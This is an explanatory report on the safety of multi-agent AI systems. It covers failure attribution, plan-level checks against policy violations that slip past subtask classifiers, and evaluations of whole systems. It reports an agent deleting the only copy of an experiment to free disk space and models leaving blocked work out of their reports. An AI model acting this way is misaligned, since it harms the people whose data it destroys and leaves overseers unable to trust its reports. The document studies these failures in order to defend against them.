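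Failures are hard to trace partly because the records are incomplete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 21% of the failures in Zhang's benchmark cannot be reliably traced, because the records show what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. The researchers built a new set of 220 failures with complete records. Using one method, a model found the step responsible in 30% of them, but in only 17% when the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Testing suspicious steps by rerunning the system from those points raised the figure to 33.3%. Developers who want to trace failures should therefore save each agent's full context as well as its messages.

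Some of the disagreement is about what it means to cause a failure. Suppose a research agent invents a fact, and a checker meant to catch such errors misses it. Under Zhang's definition, the research agent caused the failure because its error came first. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. The two answers suggest different repairs, and a developer may want to make both.

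Neither definition handles a composition failure well. When the three purchasing agents each spent $90 against a joint limit of $200, reducing any one order to $20 would have kept the total within the limit. Under the earliest-error rule, an investigator who counted the orders as errors would blame whichever agent ordered first, even though it stayed within its own $100 limit. An investigator who did not count them as errors would have no agent to blame. A search for the agent and step at fault cannot produce the useful finding, which is that nobody was tracking the total.

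### Is a single agent any easier to trace?

These results don't seem to count against dividing a system, because failures don't seem easier to trace in a single agent. The full records included failures by a single agent using tools, and the model found the right step in 29.6% of those, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for two kinds of team. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that failures are easier or harder to trace in teams.

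In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by single agents on programming, computer use and science. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. After a first mistake, the agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

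Some runs that passed their final test also did damage. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test recorded the task as solved. An overseer who checks only the result will miss this kind of harm, whether one agent did the work or many.

Training can make models more accurate at tracing failures. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on the mistakes they had labelled, and it located failures better than the much larger models. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each computer-use task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

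High scores on tests of tracing failures to their source can also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark whose makers had inserted an error into each run. In one of its agent systems, the insertion left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of those runs by trying to diagnose the problem. A tool that had learned such a cue would be of little use on natural failures.

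Imperfect tracing can still show developers which component to improve first, though it isn't enough to determine what went wrong in a particular accident. Across all the failures of one hand-built team, every method that Zhang and colleagues tried attributed the most to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did.

### Subtask checks and plan-level checks

Preventing a failure may be easier than tracing it. Many systems use a classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to check each subtask before an agent starts it. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, studies plans that pass these checks even though the whole plan breaks company policy.

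In one scenario, a user asks for live customer account figures that board members can view on their own devices before a meeting. The coordinator divides the job into three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them for a reporting tool, and publish them with automatic updates. Each subtask is routine, but together they put customers' personal details in an outside workspace without the approval that the policy requires.

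The researchers generated 14 requests like this one in finance, information security and human resources. They counted 10 of the 14 plans (71%) as violations even though every subtask had passed its checks. That number needs several qualifications:

- The sample is tiny. With 10 out of 14, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.
- The requests were written to look harmless and produce a violation, so 71% says nothing about how often ordinary requests go wrong.
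- Although the study used six classifiers, only two could block a subtask. One of the others flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, but it was no better than chance at telling bad plans from harmless ones.
- The agents never carried out the plans. A fairly small open model wrote them, and the researchers did not test the systems that companies actually use.

Some of the gap evidently comes from weak classifiers rather than from checking subtasks separately, which casts doubt on Ahad and colleagues' conclusion that no improvement in checking single subtasks could close it. When they asked a language model to look for violations within single steps, it found one in each of the 14 plans. In the board meeting example, a careful reviewer could object to "publish these records to an outside service" without seeing the other two subtasks.

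The study also lacks a single-agent baseline. A lone agent asked to put customer data on board members' devices might have done the same. The coordinating model objected to none of its own plans when asked to judge them without seeing the policy. Missing information about the policy may therefore matter as much as the division into subtasks.

The proposed remedy is to check the whole plan before any agent starts work. A set of fixed rules traces data through the plan and flags four patterns: data leaving the company, a request for more data than the job needs, an automatic change that nobody approved, and a combination of personal details that could identify someone. A language model also reads the complete plan alongside the policy, and it can call the plan unsafe only if it cites the clause that the plan would violate.

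The combined check caught all 10 violations and passed all 8 harmless plans in the comparison. The perfect detection rate is partly circular, because a plan counted as a violation only if this same language model had called it unsafe. The data rules flagged three of the four plans the model was unsure about, so the model may have missed some real violations. Eight harmless plans are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A check that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still pass all eight about 6% of the time.

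A plan-level check is sensible even though this evidence for it is limited. It takes one extra model call and covers connections that a subtask check misses. It resembles the planning stage that Bellay and colleagues proposed for agents whose separate actions are harmless. But it can only find problems that are in the plan. The sepsis program's missed cases appeared only when somebody ran the finished program, so a program built from a good plan still needs a final test of the kind a safety lead carries out.

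### What reports leave out

People who oversee a team usually read the coordinator's final report, and the coordinator reads reports from its sub-agents. Each report may leave out something its reader needs. In November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

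OpenAI's finding concerns reports in general, but the same omission would be worse inside a team. Suppose the coordinator in the web shop example asks a sub-agent whether the export helper writes e-mail addresses to a log. The sub-agent cannot open one of the helper's files, reads the rest and replies that it found no problem. The coordinator cannot tell this answer from one based on a complete search, so it tells the user the page is safe. The user has even less chance of discovering that nobody read the file.

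OpenAI reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Compaction can lose information within a single agent, so to reduce those losses OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026, a way to keep notes from one context to the next instead of compressing everything again.

Another remedy is to replace free text between components with a form. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that doesn't mention where the contractor lives. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty boxes for departure airport and class of travel would stop the booking until somebody asked.

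A form catches only the omissions its designer foresaw. A box for "anything you could not check" would cover the unread file, but the sub-agent would still have to notice the gap and report it honestly. Software could help by listing every failed tool call beside the report, since the scaffold records those calls even if the sub-agent doesn't mention them.

### Can a coordinator explain its sub-agents' work?

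The fourth prediction about modular systems was that a centre that receives only results from its parts cannot accurately report how the parts reached them, and may make up an explanation. The evidence for this in humans goes well beyond the study of shoppers and stockings.

Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment in which students read a job applicant's file and judged her on qualities such as sympathy and intelligence. The researchers varied details of the file, including whether she had spilled coffee in an interview or been in a car accident. For most of the judgements, the students were wrong about which details had influenced them. Their explanations closely matched the guesses of people who had only been told about the details and asked how each would affect a judgement. The students seem to have relied on the same common-sense theories as these outsiders, even though they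 experienced their explanations as self-knowledge.

Split-brain patients are a more dramatic case. Surgeons cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it explained the shovel with the information it had.

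Carruthers built a general theory of self-knowledge on evidence of this kind in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. He argues that people never observe their own judgements and decisions directly. They infer them from what they see, feel and silently say to themselves, much as they infer other people's thoughts. They are usually right, because they have far more evidence about themselves than about anyone else. On his account, people make up explanations when this normal process of interpretation goes wrong for lack of evidence.

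Many psychologists think people have more direct access than this. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts fairly accurately if they speak while solving a problem, but become unreliable when they have to explain their reasons afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a good deal about what they attend to and what they intend, but found that they are weak at explaining causes.

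A coordinator that sees only a short report is in a similar position to the patient's left hemisphere. If a user asks why the search sub-agent recommended one helper over another, the coordinator has only the report and a general idea of how programmers choose helpers. It can easily write a plausible answer from these, but the true reason might be that the search tool listed that helper first. Shen and colleagues saw something similar when one agent documented that the news recommender minimised misinformation while another agent's code promoted it.

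An experimenter could adapt the study of the job applicant to test coordinators. The coordinator and a fresh copy of the same model would each read the sub-agent's report and explain its choice. If the coordinator's explanations matched the hidden cause no better than the copy's did, it would be guessing. The experimenter could also change the order of the search results, like the position of the stockings, and see whether the explanations mentioned the order.

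Unlike the patient's left hemisphere, which had no record of what the right one had seen, a coordinator can look up everything that a sub-agent read and wrote if the scaffold saves it. This record resembles the spoken reports that Ericsson and Simon trusted, because the sub-agent produced it while working. A coordinator that checks the record before it answers may give an accurate account. The weakness therefore comes from how developers design reports, and they can correct much of it.

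Even a full record leaves out the model's internal computation. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to find the failing step from the activations inside seven small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short records, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. Strengthening the link between the parts of the network that attended to the failing step and the parts that produced the model's answers raised the accuracy of those answers to 30%. The model had evidently encoded useful information that was missing from its answers.

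The comparison between the probe and the model is somewhat uneven, because the researchers trained the probe on labelled failures and gave the model no such training. But the result suggests that a single model's answers can leave out information it has encoded. Dividing work between agents can lose further information, since the coordinator sees only part of what the sub-agent wrote. An overseer should therefore check a coordinator's explanation against the records.

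### Testing the model or the whole system

Most of the safety evidence that developers publish is about an individual model, often in one setting. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This test is more informative than one in chat because the model has tools and realistic work to do. But the result is only about that model in that setting. Another company might give the same model different instructions, connect it to a customer database and let it direct twenty sub-agents.

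Anthropic's risk report argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

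METR was therefore assessing more than a model, since monitoring is part of the system and the organisation around it. METR's reliance on the model's limited ability also raises a problem for teams of agents, since METR itself believed the Hugging Face agents had achieved more together than any of them could have alone. A safety argument based on what a model cannot do has to cover what many copies of it can do together, with the tools and communication they will actually have.

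Reid and colleagues argue that the thing to govern is the system, because some failures arise only when agents interact and others spread from one agent to the next. They discuss four practices that teams of agents make harder:

- Attribution: finding out which agents and people were responsible for an outcome.
- Authorisation: making sure that every agent, including one started by another agent, acts with somebody's permission.
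- Oversight: keeping the agents' activity visible, understandable and slow enough for people to intervene.
- Evaluation: establishing that the system is fit for its purpose, both before it goes into use and afterwards.

The parts of a system still need testing even when the whole is examined. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that many of the failures they describe begin with a single agent's error. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in the consultancy, so the choice of component can matter more than how the components are arranged. Testing the parts is also enough to check a compositional property, such as obeying a ban on unapproved suppliers, but checking whether a recommender spreads false news requires testing the finished product.

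Who can test a system of agents depends on who controls them. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can test the whole system and change any part. When several organisations share a platform, each can test only its own agents and must rely on common rules for the rest. On the open internet, an agent may deal with others that have no known owner, and nobody can test the combination in advance. A company can move from the first situation to the last without noticing. For example, if a web shop builds an agent to serve people and a customer sends an agent to do the shopping, the shop's agent becomes part of a larger system.

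For now, the first situation is the most common. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives from Australia and elsewhere in mid-2026, they found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose, except in programming. Their report offers a choice of safeguards for each situation and does not recommend new laws. It also identifies gaps that no single company can fill, such as the lack of common standards for establishing an agent's identity.

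Test results for whole systems are also harder to keep up to date. A system with five components, each available in three versions, has 3⁵ = 243 possible configurations, and a result for one may not hold for another. Swapping in a cheaper summariser changes the system even if the main model stays the same. At a minimum, test reports should list the model, instructions, tools and memory settings they cover, so that operators can tell when a change has made the results out of date.
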